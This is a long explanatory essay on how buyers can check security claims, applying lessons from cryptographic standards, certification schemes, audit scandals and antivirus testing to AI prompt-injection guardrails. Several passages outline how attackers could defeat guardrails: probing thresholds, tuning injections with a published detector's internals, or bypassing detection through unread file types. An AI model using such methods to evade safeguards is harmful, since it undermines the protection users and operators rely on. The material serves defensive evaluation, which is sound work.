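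The finding leaves very little room for cheating. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds from each, it had about a billion choices, or 2^30. The best-known suggestion for how it might have rigged the curves needed 2^70, about a trillion times as many. Roughly half the seeds that should have qualified don't appear in the standard, and nobody knows why. Valsorda's allowance of 16 seeds per starting time is meant to cover that. Most specialists trusted the curves anyway, but a note in 2000 giving the starting times would have prevented 26 years of doubt among everyone else.

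An innocent-looking explanation isn't always enough, though. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), "a sabotage cost assessment", examines how someone could rig a standard and still satisfy the public. The researchers generated curves using natural-looking methods, trying many variations until the published numbers contained the characters BADA55 ("badass").

A guardrail vendor has the same kind of freedom when it reports a test. With ten public datasets, five possible thresholds and four defensible rules for what counts as harmful, it can run 200 tests and publish the best result. That is far fewer than the NSA's billion, but a flattering score is much easier to find by chance than a weak curve. In both cases, the remedy is to explain the choices, preferably before anyone knows the result.

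### Where the comparison with AI tools breaks down

A guardrail's protection comes from the whole trained model, not from a key. Every customer shares that model, and the vendor can't replace it quickly. The insurer could keep its alert threshold secret, but a choice among 100 thresholds provides less than 7 bits of secrecy, and an attacker can find the approximate threshold by sending prompts. Changing the threshold would also change the number of false alarms.

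Guardrails that detect prompt injection also lack proofs that link their security to a hard mathematical problem. Cryptographers have such proofs for some encryption schemes, showing that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that has long defeated mathematicians, such as factoring very large numbers. The lack of a proof matters less than it may seem, since AES has none either, and people trust it because so many capable attackers have failed to break it. The hard problems can also turn out to be easier than expected. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, adds that weakening the assumption that a problem is hard does not necessarily break the encryption people use.

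A bigger obstacle is that AI tools have no stable definition of a break. For a cipher, any method faster than trying every key counts, even if it is only four times faster. For a guardrail, what counts as harmful depends on the customer, so vendor and buyer can disagree in good faith. Curtin found that claims of unbreakable encryption usually relied on a narrow definition of "break", and the same trick is easier with a looser word such as "unsafe". But some AI failures are as clear as a recovered key, such as a chatbot emailing a customer's file to an outsider. A vendor can make a claim about such events precise enough for strangers to refute, and buyers should prefer such claims.

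Testing also differs, because a guardrail vendor can quietly retrain its product to resist a published attack while leaving it open to a slightly different one. Nobody can do that to AES, so published attacks on it stay useful.

### Should vendors publish detectors and test sets?

One argument for publishing a detector is that outside researchers could look for flaws and buyers could run it on their own traffic without negotiating for access. Liu found the overlap between PIGuard's training data and a benchmark only because the training data was public. Some vendors feared that publishing would help hackers, but Curtin answered that hackers would take the program apart anyway.

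That answer is weaker for a guardrail on the vendor's own servers. The attacker has no copy and can only send prompts and see what happens, while the vendor can log the attempts and block the attacker. With a published detector, the attacker could try a million variations in private, use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording lower the score, and send the insurer only the finished attack. Secrecy therefore gives a guardrail some protection, but one leak would remove it for every customer.

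The buyer can ask the vendor to measure how much of the protection depends on secrecy. If the testers who took 31 hours in the sample claim need only two with the full design, the insurer may still buy the product, but it will know how much protection it could lose if a dishonest employee at the vendor leaked the design. Vendors have little excuse for hiding their training sources, their test method and the product's known weaknesses, because they can describe these without giving an attacker much help.

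Test sets need a different rule. If a tester publishes one, others can check the labels and repeat the scoring, as readers of DKnownAI's comparison could with its counts. But vendors can then train on it, so later scores mean less. Testers can get most of both benefits by keeping the current set private, releasing a few sample items to show buyers what kinds of cases it contains, and publishing the full set once they have replaced it.

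### Ways to check a claim without publishing everything

The tester can prove that it did not alter a private test set after seeing the results, by publishing a cryptographic hash of it first. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A test of several guardrails could use it like this:

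1. The tester puts the prompts, labels and scoring rules into one file and adds a long random string.
2. It publishes the file's hash, with a date, before any vendor submits a product.
3. Each vendor fixes a version and settings for the test.
4. The tester runs the test and publishes the scores.
5. When the test set is due for replacement, the tester releases the file. Anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one from step 2.

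The random string prevents a vendor from using the hash to work out what the file contains. If the file contained only 20 harmful-or-harmless labels, there would be about a million possible files, and the vendor could hash each one until it found a match.

This procedure has limits. A hash can't show that the test was fair, or that nobody passed the file to a favoured vendor. A dishonest tester could also publish hashes of ten test sets and later reveal only the one it liked, so testers should announce the number of test sets in advance. When a guardrail runs on the vendor's servers, the tester can't tell whether customers get the version it tested.

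Research on AI models may eventually solve that last problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. Applied to a guardrail, such proofs could show that the insurer's chatbot uses the same version that was tested, but not whether that version works well.

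A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing the details. Google used one in March 2026, after its researchers designed more efficient programs, called circuits, that a future quantum computer could use to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the researchers kept the circuits secret and published a proof that third parties could verify.

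Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had quantum circuits for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, but kept the circuits secret. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how, within weeks, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof that it had better circuits than Google's on every measure. It had no such circuits and had exploited flaws in Google's proving software. Google fixed the flaws, and its scientific claims stood. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other people reproduced and improved the secret circuits in about two months. Gidney, one of the Google researchers, wrote that they had not expected the proofs to survive the year, while Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, judged that the secrecy had backfired. The false proof from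 Trail of Bits shows why a buyer offered a mathematical proof about a guardrail would need to ask who had checked the software that produced it.

A simpler option is for the vendor to show its design or full results to trusted specialists, who publish a conclusion without the details. Curtin allowed that a product reviewed under a non-disclosure agreement might be perfectly adequate, but asked how a non-expert could know whether to trust the vendor. Schneier advised asking for the reviewers' names and a copy of the review.

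In November 2026, amid rumours that AI had broken common encryption, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such advances and advise on how to disclose them. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported at the launch that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break. The group lists its members by name, so outsiders can check for conflicts of interest. Two of them, Alessandro Chiesa and Giacomo Fenzi, also co-wrote Anthropic's work on provable inference. Anyone reading the group's views on an Anthropic finding would want to know this, though it is no reason to reject the two members' judgement. AI guardrails have no equivalent group, although AISI does similar work for the largest AI companies.

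Researchers can also delay publication. Midnight Blue gave the authorities more than a year and a half to prepare before it revealed the TETRA flaws. In November 2026, Anthropic privately shared findings about lattice cryptography, the basis of some newer encryption standards, then published them at the end of the month. Knodel defends such waiting, though the rumours that spread in the meantime show that it has a drawback. Delay suits guardrails well, because vendors can usually update them much faster than a transport system can replace its cards. A tester who finds a way past the insurer's guardrail could give the vendor 30 days, then publish the method whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

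### The weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in private

A much larger claim was checked privately in December 2026. On 2 December, the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to name the algorithms and directed journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery.

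In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They are withholding their methods. They also said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

Outsiders have good reason to believe the weaknesses exist. Two competing companies reported them, a British agency with its own experts called the discovery valid, and both companies are moving an expensive change to their own systems up to the first half of 2027. But the British agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation isn't fully independent. Outsiders also can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, because nobody has told them which algorithms are affected or what resources an attack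 would take.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could explain the situation are staying quiet, and argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, which is a reasonable request given the history of Dual_EC_DRBG. Following the official advice also means trading one kind of trust for another. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the advice because the replacement algorithms are all relatively new.

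Private checking suits this claim better than it suits most claims about guardrails, because the companies say they found a weakness. Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone with the code can run it and see whether it recovers the keys. Smaller improvements take more expert work to check. An examiner could confirm just as easily that a particular document gets past the insurer's guardrail. But a vendor usually wants the examiner to confirm that no such document exists, which no private demonstration can show. The examiner can only report the conditions of the test, and a buyer needs those even if the attacks stay secret.

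## What have security certificates and paid audits shown about products?

Many buyers lack the time or skill to examine a security product, so they ask for a certificate instead. Governments have run certification schemes for decades, so researchers can compare the assurances in certificates with the problems that emerged later.

The best-known scheme is Common Criteria, an international standard from the 1990s. Labs have used it to evaluate firewalls and smart cards. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) notes that it has also been used for systems that identify rubbish bins so that households can be billed by how full they are.

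### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Suppose the maker of the insurer's guardrail wanted a certificate. It would go through these steps:

1. The vendor writes a *security target*, which states what it wants evaluated, what security functions the product has, and what it assumes about the product's surroundings.
2. It may base this document on a *protection profile*, a ready-made list of requirements for one type of product, such as payment terminals.
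3. It chooses an *evaluation assurance level* from 1 to 7, which fixes how much evidence the examiners must see.
4. It picks a licensed commercial lab and pays for the evaluation. NIST (2000) calls the paying party the sponsor and notes that this is often the product's developer. The lab studies the documents, tests the product and looks for weaknesses.
5. A government body checks the lab's results and issues the certificate. In the United States, the NSA manages the programme that does this.

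Security certification takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of thousands of certificates.

Much of a certificate's value depends on the first step, in which the vendor largely decides what the evaluation will cover. If the guardrail's security target covered only administrators' passwords and the protection of stored logs, the product could earn a certificate without anyone sending it a prompt injection. Part 1 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), says that nobody should present the evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole, but a buyer has to read the security target to see which parts were evaluated.

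The assumptions behind a certificate matter as much as the security functions it covers. Janovsky and colleagues cite an analysis of a version of Windows that held a level 4 certificate. The evaluation was based on the assumption that users would be well managed and not hostile, but companies buy security products to stop hostile people.

### What a higher level means

Part 5 of the standard, also in Common Criteria (2022), names the seven levels. The last column shows how strong an attacker the product must resist when the lab looks for weaknesses.

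| Level | Official name | Attacker's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Basic |
| 2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
| 5 | Semi-formally verified designed and tested | Moderate |
| 6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

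At level 1, the lab confirms that the product works as its documentation says, and can do so without the vendor's help. From level 4 up, the lab also sees source code or its equivalent. Level 7 requires a mathematical description of the design.

A Common Criteria level measures how closely a lab examined the product. According to Common Criteria India, the Indian government's scheme, a higher level does not necessarily mean "better security", only that the lab has verified the vendor's claims more extensively. A higher level also requires resistance to stronger attackers, which is some evidence of strength, but only for the functions in the security target. A guardrail certified at level 5 for protecting its logs could be worse at stopping attacks than one with no certificate.

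Janovsky and colleagues tested whether products certified at higher levels have fewer security flaws. They matched 5,356 certificates against a US government database of known flaws and found at least one flaw for 362 products. Leaving out smart cards, whose flaws rarely reach the database, they found almost no correlation between a product's level and its number of flaws (−0.02, where −1 would mean that higher levels always went with fewer flaws). Products certified at higher levels did tend to have less severe flaws (a correlation of −0.28).

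These numbers can't show whether closer examination made the products safer. High-level products are often of a different type from low-level ones, and researchers may look harder for flaws in popular products. The matching was also imperfect, with about 89% of checked matches correct. Still, the numbers give buyers no reason to expect fewer known flaws in a level 4 product than in a level 2 product.

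### The move to fixed requirements

When vendors choose their own requirements, two firewalls with the same level may have passed quite different evaluations. According to Black Box, a hardware vendor, in 2013 the US scheme stopped accepting evaluations based on levels and switched to protection profiles, which set the same requirements for every vendor of a given type of product. International groups now write some profiles, and Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* lists their members as vendors, test labs, governments and academics.

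The change makes products easier to compare, but some profiles demand "exact conformance", which prohibits an evaluation from going beyond the profile. A vendor with a stronger product therefore can't get credit for the difference. The labels can also confuse buyers. Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation* warns that a certificate under a shared profile may mention "EAL 1", which looks like a low grade but is just what the profile specifies. Evaluations based on levels also continue alongside the newer ones.

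A fixed profile is useful only if its contents are sound. *Thinking Inside the Box*, by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, describes a 1999 profile for cash machines that contained clip art and a statement that it had "elected not to include any security policy".

A profile for AI guardrails could require every vendor to report detection and false alarm rates at the same threshold. It would have to specify the test method but let the lab supply new attacks each time, because vendors would tune their products to any test cases it listed.

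### Flaws that testing caught

The best evidence for certification comes from cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that carries out encryption. US federal agencies must buy modules that meet the FIPS 140 standard. Accredited labs test the modules, and NIST and its Canadian partner validate the results.

In 2002, NIST reported that 80 of the 164 modules it surveyed had security flaws when vendors submitted them, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). The flaws involved physical security, random number generation or the handling of keys. Labs also found security flaws in 88 of 332 implementations of individual algorithms. In 2011, NIST reported in a handout, *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, that 61% of modules had flaws and that vendors had corrected them during testing.

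These are real improvements to products that people went on to use. NIST also claimed that without the programme, the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This claim is harder to accept because some vendors may have submitted unfinished modules expecting the lab to find the mistakes, and might have checked more carefully without a lab. NIST was also reporting on the success of its own programme, and the percentages don't distinguish serious flaws from minor ones.

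Many cryptographic tests have a known right answer, an advantage that guardrail testing lacks. For a given key and message, AES must produce one particular output, which a lab can check in a fraction of a second. But the lab checks only that a module follows the standard, so products containing the suspect random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could pass.

The programme has trouble keeping up, even though it has right answers to check against. NIST (2025) described module validation as heavily manual and out of step with the speed of technology. While vendors wait to pass, they can advertise that they are on NIST's *IUT list*, which names modules that are at a lab for testing. NIST describes the list as "a marketing service for vendors" and doesn't have detailed information about the modules on it. A vendor that advertises that it is "listed by NIST" may therefore have done no more than sign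 a contract with a lab and deliver the module and its documents.

### Flaws that testing missed

In 2008, Drimer and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published a study of two widely used payment terminal models, the devices into which shoppers put a bank card and type a PIN. They had bought the terminals online for less than $20 each. Visa had approved both models under rules that gave vendors four ways to qualify. For example, a vendor could show that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that inserting a PIN-stealing bug would take more than ten hours.

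The researchers defeated one terminal, the Ingenico i3300, with a bent paperclip. They pushed it through a hole in a compartment at the back until it touched a wire that carried the card details and PIN without encryption. For the other terminal, the Dione Xtreme, they drilled a small hole and used a needle. With some practice, they could attach either tap in minutes. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC and captured a journalist's card details and PIN, with the consent of the journalist and the shop's owner.

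Much of the terminals' protection worked as intended and guarded the banks' and merchants' keys well, but the customers' data crossed an exposed wire nearby. Drimer and colleagues thought it possible that no cheap, compact terminal could meet the requirements, in which case the labs had approved terminals that could not have met them.

APACS, the British banks' trade association, called the Ingenico terminal "Common Criteria Evaluated", a claim that was also much weaker than it sounded. A licensed lab had examined the terminal, but no government body had checked the lab's work, so the terminal was never "Common Criteria Certified". APACS wouldn't name the lab or release its report. GCHQ, the British agency responsible for the scheme, said it would object only if somebody falsely used the word "certified". A buyer who sees "evaluated against", "aligned with" or "compliant with" a standard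 should therefore look for the product on the certifying body's own list.

Murdoch and colleagues also describe a product with excellent protection in the part that the lab examined. The IBM 4758 was a security module that banks used to store their most valuable keys. It held the highest FIPS 140 rating, level 4, and had layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The evaluation left out the software that told the module which operations to allow, and an attacker could use that software to extract the keys without touching the hardware:

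1. The module would export a long, 112-bit key only if another 112-bit key encrypted it, because attackers could find a 56-bit key by trying every possibility.
2. But it would also generate 56-bit keys. The attacker asked for two of these and found their values by trial, which took two days in 2001.
3. The software didn't tie the two halves of a long key together. The attacker could join the two short keys into one 112-bit key, which the module accepted as strong.
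4. The attacker exported the bank's keys under this new key and, knowing its value, decrypted them.

An AI guardrail could fail in the same way. A lab might certify a detector that scores prompts accurately, even though the surrounding software lets an attacker bypass it by uploading a file type the detector doesn't read.

In 2017, researchers found a serious flaw in the part of a product that its certificate covered. The German manufacturer Infineon made chips for identity cards, passports and security keys, with certificates at level 5 or above. Matúš Nemec and colleagues, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, found that the chips' software made weak keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature system. The attack, which they called ROCA, affected more than a billion devices, according to the university's security research group, CRoCS (2026).

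An RSA public key is the product of two very large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can work out those primes has broken the key. To save time, Infineon's software built each prime *p* with a formula:

*p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed number that anyone can calculate, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. Only *k* and *a* are secret. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but *k* and *a* together have only about 99 bits of randomness. Longer keys had the same structure. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common size, would cost at most $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing.

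The formula also leaves a pattern in the public key, so anyone who knows the pattern can recognise a weak key almost at once. The researchers found it by studying keys the chips had produced, without seeing Infineon's code. Two of the certificates that Janovsky and colleagues examined listed the RSA software by version number, so the certification covered it. The labs had missed the problem, and few other people could look for it in the code because vendors kept it secret.

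Certificates also did little to help governments identify affected cards. In June 2017, an Austrian provider sent EU member states a memo that named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's national identity cards contained the flawed software, but the country learned that they were affected only in early September, shortly before elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues later traced references between certificates and found more than 100 certificates pointing to the chips that had prompted the memo. Estonia's card was not among them because it used a different certified chip with the same software. An insurer could have similar trouble identifying affected guardrail products if several were built on one open model and somebody found a way to defeat that model.

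### When the product or its surroundings change

A certificate applies to a particular version of a product. Vendors can report small changes through "maintenance updates" without repeating the full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 maintenance updates that followed the discovery of a flaw. One fixed three flaws three years after the product was certified, although all three had been public before certification. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so that users would keep it switched off. According to several others, the flaws were outside the scope of the certificate, but the reasons were given in a document that the public can't see.

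This is a bigger problem for AI products, because a guardrail vendor may retrain its model every few weeks to stop new attacks. If each update needs a new evaluation, customers using the certified version will be exposed to attacks that the vendor already knows how to stop. Without new evaluations, the certificate will soon apply only to a version that nobody uses.

Murdoch and colleagues trace many of these problems to the industry forgetting advice from 1970, when a US defence task force chaired by Willis Ware proposed separate certificates for a system's design and for each installation, with periodic rechecks. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates cover only designs. An installation certificate would require someone to visit the insurer and confirm that uploaded invoices pass through the guardrail, that staff have not raised the threshold to stop complaints, and that someone reads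 the alerts.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner

In his report, Ware also expected the examiners to work for the organisation responsible for the system. Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the vendor selects and pays the lab, so it has a reason to choose one that asks few questions. The government body can withdraw a lab's licence, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where it had. They also report that labs with high standards complained of losing business.

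Drimer and colleagues suggested rewarding anyone who found a flaw that a lab had missed in a certified product. The reward would be $10,000 for a level 3 product and $100,000 for a level 4 product. The certification bodies would pay it, which would give them a reason to discipline careless labs.

Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) examines what happens when a seal is easy to get. Edelman compared seals with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company he had advised, which tested sites for things like spam and harmful downloads. He found that 5.4% of sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

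Akerlof's model of the used-car market helps explain this. If dishonest sites can get a seal as easily as honest ones, the seal is worth most to the sites with the most to hide. But Edelman found that sites with a stricter seal, from the Better Business Bureau, were slightly more trustworthy than other sites. The ratings didn't measure exactly what TRUSTe had promised to check, since a site can follow its privacy policy and still send too much email. Even so, customers who took TRUSTe's seal as a sign of general safety would have done better to ignore it.

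In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment that changed how auditors were hired. Edelman's study couldn't show the effect of such a change. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

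The new system made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- A second team returned to some of the factories, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The second team found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty between auditors don't fully explain the improvement.

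Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much factories differ from one another), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This effect is modest compared with the change in the reports, but it matters more because it means better auditing reduced actual pollution.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't say with confidence how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might do little without the repeat measurements. The experiment also covered one industry regulator in one state, and the factories had to be audited. AI vendors mostly volunteer for certification, so a vendor that expected a strict auditor could decide not to apply.

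Pollution measurements are also easier to recheck than most claims about AI, because a second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney. The nearest equivalent for AI products is a test for a clear failure, such as a chatbot emailing a file to an outsider, which a second lab can repeat if it has the same version of the product. A group of insurers could pay into a common fund, assign labs to guardrail vendors at random, and have a second lab repeat a tenth of the tests. The government check in Common Criteria is weaker than a repeat test if officials review the lab's report without testing the product again.

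### The allegations against Delve

Companies that sell software to other businesses are more likely to show buyers a SOC 2 report than a Common Criteria certificate. SOC 2 is an *attestation*, an auditor's signed opinion on an organisation's description of its own controls. Controls are safeguards such as removing a former employee's access within a day. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules, and the auditor must be independent of the company. A Type I report covers how the controls were designed on one date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

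Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for these audits. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused it of faking much of the process. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) describes working with other customers of the company after receiving an email about a leaked spreadsheet that linked to clients' audit reports. According to an analysis of the leak summarised in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports had nearly identical standard wording, including the same grammatical errors. The analysis also found that all 259 Type II reports had the same conclusions word for word, including a sentence with a word missing.

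Shared wording does not prove fraud, since auditors commonly use templates and many small software companies have similar controls. DeepDelver's other allegations are more serious: auditors' conclusions written before any independent review, ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and public "trust pages" that listed security measures before the customer had done any work. If the conclusions did come first, the reports provide no evidence about the customers' security, even if some happen to be accurate.

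Delve denied the claims. It said that it doesn't issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their opinions, and that the supposed fake evidence consisted of standard templates. It also said that customers can choose their own auditors, but DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of clients in the previous six months had used one of two firms. The allegations were still unproven on 21 May, when Chio (2026) discussed the case in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Chio runs a company that assesses the risk of using outside vendors, which benefits from doubts about SOC 2.

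DeepDelver's account also shows why customers might put up with a poor audit. Like the factories in Gujarat, DeepDelver's company wanted a clean report more than an accurate one. It lacked the time to rewrite the standard policies, so it adopted them knowing they were inaccurate. Delve also lowered its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour security test.

The people who rely on such reports usually see them one at a time, so an insurer that received one of the 494 would have had no reason to suspect that the rest looked the same. A professional body or a large buyer with hundreds of reports on file could compare them with simple software. An insurer with only one report can still ask the auditor who designed the tests, who collected the evidence, and whether the vendor's compliance software supplied any of the conclusions.

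### What SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 cover

Suppose the guardrail vendor now shows the insurer a genuine SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate.

| Document | What somebody examined | What the insurer still needs to test |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls over its systems and customers' data | How many attacks the guardrail catches and how many false alarms it raises |
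| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the vendor manages the AI that it develops or uses | The same, unless the vendor shares its own test results |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The safeguards of a particular AI agent, including technical tests | How the guardrail performs in the insurer's own chatbot |

The SOC 2 report is useful because the guardrail reads every prompt, including customers' medical details and bank records, and the insurer needs to know that the vendor protects this data. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. An audit of processing integrity may not test the guardrail's decisions. For example, if the vendor's control is "we run our detection tests before each release", the auditor will mainly check that staff ran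 the tests and usually won't judge whether the attacks in them were realistic.

The insurer should read the whole report, starting with the auditor's opinion and the list of exceptions, which shows where controls failed. It should also check that the report's description covers the guardrail itself. A vendor's report could be clean but cover only an older product, or it could leave out the cloud company that runs the vendor's model.

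ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certification body checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks and effects of its AI systems, carried out internal audits and corrected problems. The standard lists 38 controls, including one on testing AI systems, and a company can leave some out if it explains why. The standard doesn't set a minimum detection rate for a guardrail. Two vendors could both hold the certificate even if one's product caught 50% of a set of attacks and the other's caught 95%, provided each had followed its own documented process. The certificate also doesn't replace the conformity assessment that EU law requires for some high-risk AI systems.

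The certificate is still useful to the insurer because a certified company should have records of its risk assessments and product tests, and the insurer can request the ones that concern the guardrail. A vendor may have good reasons to refuse, but then the insurer learns very little about the product from the certificate.

The AIUC-1 standard comes closest to a product test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. It combines an audit of the company's controls with technical tests of the agent, which outside testers repeat at least every three months. The tests include attempts to jailbreak the agent and to make it invent facts or misuse its tools. Frequent retesting suits fast-changing products better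 than a certificate that lasts for years.

The link to insurance could also improve the incentives, because an insurer that covers a bad product has to pay claims, while a lab that passes one may lose nothing. It would help less if the company that sets the standard earns fees from certificates while other insurers pay most of the claims, since that company then has less reason to be strict.

Even if a certified agent includes a guardrail, its good results could come mostly from the model's own refusals. Unit 42 found this with the language model behind the three cloud platforms it tested. The insurer would need results with the guardrail on and off, and the false-positive rate in each case.

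These documents are even less useful for alignment assurance. A SOC 2 report on a company that checks AI models for hidden aims might confirm that only authorised staff can read its clients' data, but it would not show that the company's tests can find a planted harmful tendency.

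## How do independent labs test security products, and how are they testing AI firewalls?

A certification lab checks a product against written requirements, usually one product at a time. Independent testing labs instead install several rival products, attack them all in the same way and publish the scores. Such labs have tested antivirus software and firewalls since the 1990s, and in spring 2026 two of them, SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, announced tests of AI firewalls. The older tests are relevant because vendors have had decades to find ways to score well in them without improving their products.

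### From virus lists to live attacks

The simplest antivirus test is to scan a folder of known viruses and count how many the product finds. Virus Bulletin, a British trade publication, based its VB100 award on this test in 1998. To earn the award, a product had to detect every virus on the WildList, a shared list of viruses that researchers had seen spreading. It also had to raise no false alarms on a set of clean files, so a product couldn't pass by flagging everything.

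But vendors could get the WildList too, so the award mainly showed that a company had kept up with the list. A product could pass and still miss a virus released that morning. Labs responded by collecting fresh malware during the test and visiting infected websites with each product running, as a customer might.

In 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports had about 5,500 new variants of known viruses made for its test. Antivirus companies objected that nobody should create new viruses, even in a lab, and that customers would never meet these. The first objection matters little for guardrails, because a new prompt injection on a tester's computer is only text. The second still applies to a tester who invents attacks that no criminal would bother to write. But a test without new attacks has the same weakness as the WildList.

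### Who pays the lab

A lab that gives its reports away needs another source of income. Some labs charge vendors to enter a test, some sell vendors the right to advertise their results, and many run private tests for vendors. A lab can also sell detailed reports to large customers, as NSS Labs did in the 2010s.

A lab that sells vendors the right to advertise their results has a reason to please them, even if no vendor pays for the test. SecureIQLab's *ACFW v2.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report* covers 12 cloud firewalls, which the lab tested at its own expense with about 4,500 attacks. In the press release for the results, SecureIQLab invited vendors to ask about reprint packages and badge licences. This doesn't mean the lab inflates scores, and 62 points separated the best firewall from the worst. But a lab earns more if many vendors have good results to advertise, and a test with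 several categories gives more of them a chance to do well in at least one.

Palo Alto Networks' *SecureIQLab Report* shows how vendors advertise such results. Under the headline "Palo Alto Networks dominates testing", the company boasts that it was among "only eight vendors" to pass the resiliency evaluation. The comparison covered about a dozen vendors, so roughly two thirds passed.

Some labs publish only the good results. In a 2026 test of products that detect attacks on company computers, AV-Comparatives, an Austrian lab, named the nine products that earned its certificate and gave the others private feedback. If a product isn't among the nine, buyers can't tell whether it failed or never entered. The certificate would also mean more if 30 products had tried for it than if ten had.

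### The versions that only the testers got

In April 2015, AV-Comparatives, the German lab AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of sending them a product that its customers didn't get. Qihoo's antivirus software contained several detection engines, including one licensed from the Romanian firm Bitdefender. The Bitdefender engine was on by default in the versions Qihoo sent to the labs, but off in the versions most customers downloaded, which relied on Qihoo's own engine instead. According to the labs, this gave customers weaker protection and more false alarms. The labs withdrew Qihoo's awards for the year.

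Qihoo denied wrongdoing and accused two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of gaming the tests as well. The labs found no significant advantage in Baidu's case. In May they announced that Tencent had added features to its software that made it look faster in speed tests but did little for ordinary users, and they withdrew awards from Tencent too.

The labs exposed Qihoo by comparing the software they had received with the software customers were using. The test scores alone would not have revealed the difference. When an AI firewall runs on the vendor's servers, the lab has no file to compare, and the vendor could quietly give the lab's account a stricter threshold or a larger model. A lab can make this harder by buying the service under another name and repeating part of the test from that account.

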